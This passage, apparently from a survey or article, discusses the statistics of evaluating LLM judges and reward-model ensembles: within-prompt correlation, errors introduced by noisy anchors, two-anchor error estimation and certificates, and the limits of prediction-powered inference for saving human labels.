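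Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. Every model answered some prompts poorly, and GPT-5 gave those answers low scores. This raised the overall correlation but didn't help in choosing among the four answers to a prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers the same score 67% of the time.

Landesberg found the same gap with five judges on a smaller set of prompts.

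| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Easy comparisons also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though it was no better at telling good answers apart. In a pilot with only 24 prompts, where all four answers came from the same model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved just 2.2% of the possible improvement.

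These results are about single judges, and trained reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score. But differences between prompts are at least as big a problem for reward models, because each model can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt. A developer who plans to use best-of-n selection should measure how often the models pick the same winner among similar answers to one prompt, and send the winners they agree on for checking.

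### When the anchor is wrong too

Researchers often use a stronger reward model as the outside anchor instead of human labels or an automatic check. Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in a single anchor is indistinguishable from an error that all the models share.

Noise in the anchor makes independent errors look correlated. Suppose a model's score is the true quality plus an error e, and the anchor is the true quality plus an error n. The model's measured error is the score minus the anchor, or e − n, so every model's measured error contains the same n. If five models have independent errors with variance 1, and the anchor's error also has variance 1, the measured errors have a correlation of 0.5. The five models then appear to be worth 1.7 independent votes instead of five.

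A second anchor can remove the noise. The developer measures one model's error against the first anchor and another model's error against the second, giving e₁ − n₁ and e₂ − n₂, where e is a model's error and n is an anchor's. If the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the models' errors, the covariance of these two measurements equals the covariance of e₁ and e₂. To estimate the variance of a single model's errors, the developer measures them against both anchors and takes the covariance of the results.

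The condition that errors be unrelated is hard to meet. If both anchors share the ensemble's bias towards long answers, subtracting them removes that bias from the measured errors, and the ensemble looks better than it is. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge. The two learned anchors they compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders, so at least one must have been a poor guide to quality there.

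Afrin and Shihab also turned the method into a certificate, a guaranteed limit on how far an ensemble overrates the answers it selects. The certificate uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to cancel the models' arbitrary constants. The developer estimates the variance of the ensemble's error from the two anchors, adds a safety margin for the limited sample, and calculates the limit from the total.

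They tried it on mathematics problems, with an exact check of the final answer as one anchor and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs, the typical estimated variance was 0.017, but the safety margin was about 0.61. In all 855 cases, the resulting limit was as large as the whole range of possible scores, so it ruled nothing out. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so a developer would need about 100,000 pairs to reduce it to the size of the estimate. A few hundred checks of winning answers can't give the same guarantee, but they are feasible and would reveal a common error.

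### Stretching a few human labels

Human checks are expensive, so it is natural to ask whether another language model could do most of them. Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine many cheap verdicts from a judge with a few human ones. For a panel's unanimous verdicts, the estimate is

panel's accuracy = share the judge upholds + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict).

The first term comes from the judge's scores on a large set of items that people haven't checked. The second comes from a small random sample that people have also checked. An upheld verdict scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0. Suppose the judge upholds 96% of verdicts in the large set, and in the sample it upholds 97% while people uphold 91%. The judge's rate in the sample is 6 points higher than people's, so subtracting 6 points from 96% gives a corrected estimate of 90%.

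The judge's bias cancels on average, even if it shares errors with the panel, as long as the human verdicts are right and the sample is random. Ameur and colleagues' audits used a version of this method. What a poor judge affects is the number of human labels needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, analyse a refined version that gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. They prove that the judge can stretch the human labels by a factor of at most

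1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. A correlation of 0.5 makes 300 labels worth at most 400, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth about 1,580. No other unbiased method that uses only these verdicts can do better.

Their main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The factor is then at most two, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

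For example, suppose the panel's unanimous verdicts are right 90% of the time, and so is the judge. In the best case, the judge catches all the panel's errors, so its own errors are all rejections of correct verdicts. Half its rejections are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and a job that took 350 human labels takes about 195. In the worst case, the judge makes the same errors as the panel, so it upholds every verdict and saves no labels, even though it is still right 90% of the time.

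Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings factor on an exam benchmark and a chatbot benchmark. It stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the factor, but it remained below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit on savings rises from two to four. A judge that can run code or consult a reference answer might meet that condition, but another reward model trained on the same data as the panel probably wouldn't.

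*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate how many human labels a study needs for a chosen precision when it also uses a model's ratings. It accepts that models may replace human raters where the stakes are low and the quality being rated is well defined. For safety and mental health, where ratings involve value judgements, it keeps expert ratings as the standard.
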